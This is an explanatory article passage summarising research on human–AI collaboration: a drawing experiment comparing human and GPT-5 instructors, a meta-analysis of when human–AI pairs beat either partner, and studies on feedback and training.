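| Person | Person | 2.70 |
| AI | Person | 2.27 |
| AI | AI | 1.68 |

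The ratings for the all-human and all-AI chains are calculated from differences that Hu and colleagues report. The top two rows did not differ significantly, so people could let the AI do the choosing without much loss. Letting the AI give the instructions lowered ratings more, even when a person could reject the result. In another set of experiments, either a person or an AI, picked at random, did both jobs in each round. The average rating was 2.23 when people took 75% of the rounds, 2.02 when they took half and 1.85 when they took a quarter.

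Human instructors averaged 18 words and mostly named something to change, while GPT-5 averaged 755 words and described details of fur, lighting and colour. Limiting GPT-5 to 10–30 words didn't help, so length wasn't the main problem. GPT-5 also rated the AI-led drawings above the human-led ones in early rounds, when human raters saw little difference. This may help explain why it failed to reject changes that made the drawing worse.

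All the models in the experiments are now old. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 2.25 when it did both jobs, well above GPT-5, so newer models may close the gap. A drawing is also easier to judge at a glance than most software.

The AI instructor gave orders and never asked questions, so the results are evidence against letting those models set the direction, but not against letting them ask about it. The instructor could also see the target picture. In ordinary software work, the target may exist only in the person's head, and an AI that took charge without asking would have to guess it.

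### When the pair beats the better partner

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the 370 results as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

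| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 |
| The same, when the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the pair did worse than the better partner would have done alone. Compared with that partner, pairs did worse at making decisions and better at creating content. The gain for creating content was not significantly different from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant.

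In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, people classified birds with 81% accuracy alone, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. The AI was also 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, but people were 55% accurate alone and 69% with its help, so the AI did better by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

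In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22) but far from statistically significant. Guided questioning also divides the work between the person and the AI, so very few of the experiments in the analysis resemble it.

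Typical experiments may also give people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. Only ten had conditions that told people the right answer after each case. Compared with the better of the person or the AI working alone, the average effect of teaming was +0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it, although neither figure was clearly different from zero.

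Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its advice. The effect was clearly negative (−0.31) when people got explanations without feedback, and positive but uncertain (+0.30) when they got both. Berger and colleagues think feedback lets people learn when the AI's explanations are reliable. But the pattern may have another cause, because the studies differed in other ways and none randomly assigned people to get feedback or not.

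One experiment gives some support to the idea that training can help people use advice well. In *Tool and Tutor*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 336 medical students to judge whether spots on lung scans were cancerous. Half trained on scans with an AI's annotations, and half of each group then had the AI's help in a test. Among those with help, students who had trained with the annotations rejected the AI's correct advice 16% of the time, compared with 23% for the others. Both groups rejected about two-thirds of its wrong advice. The training therefore raised acceptance of right advice only, unlike the explanations in most of Bansal and colleagues' tests.
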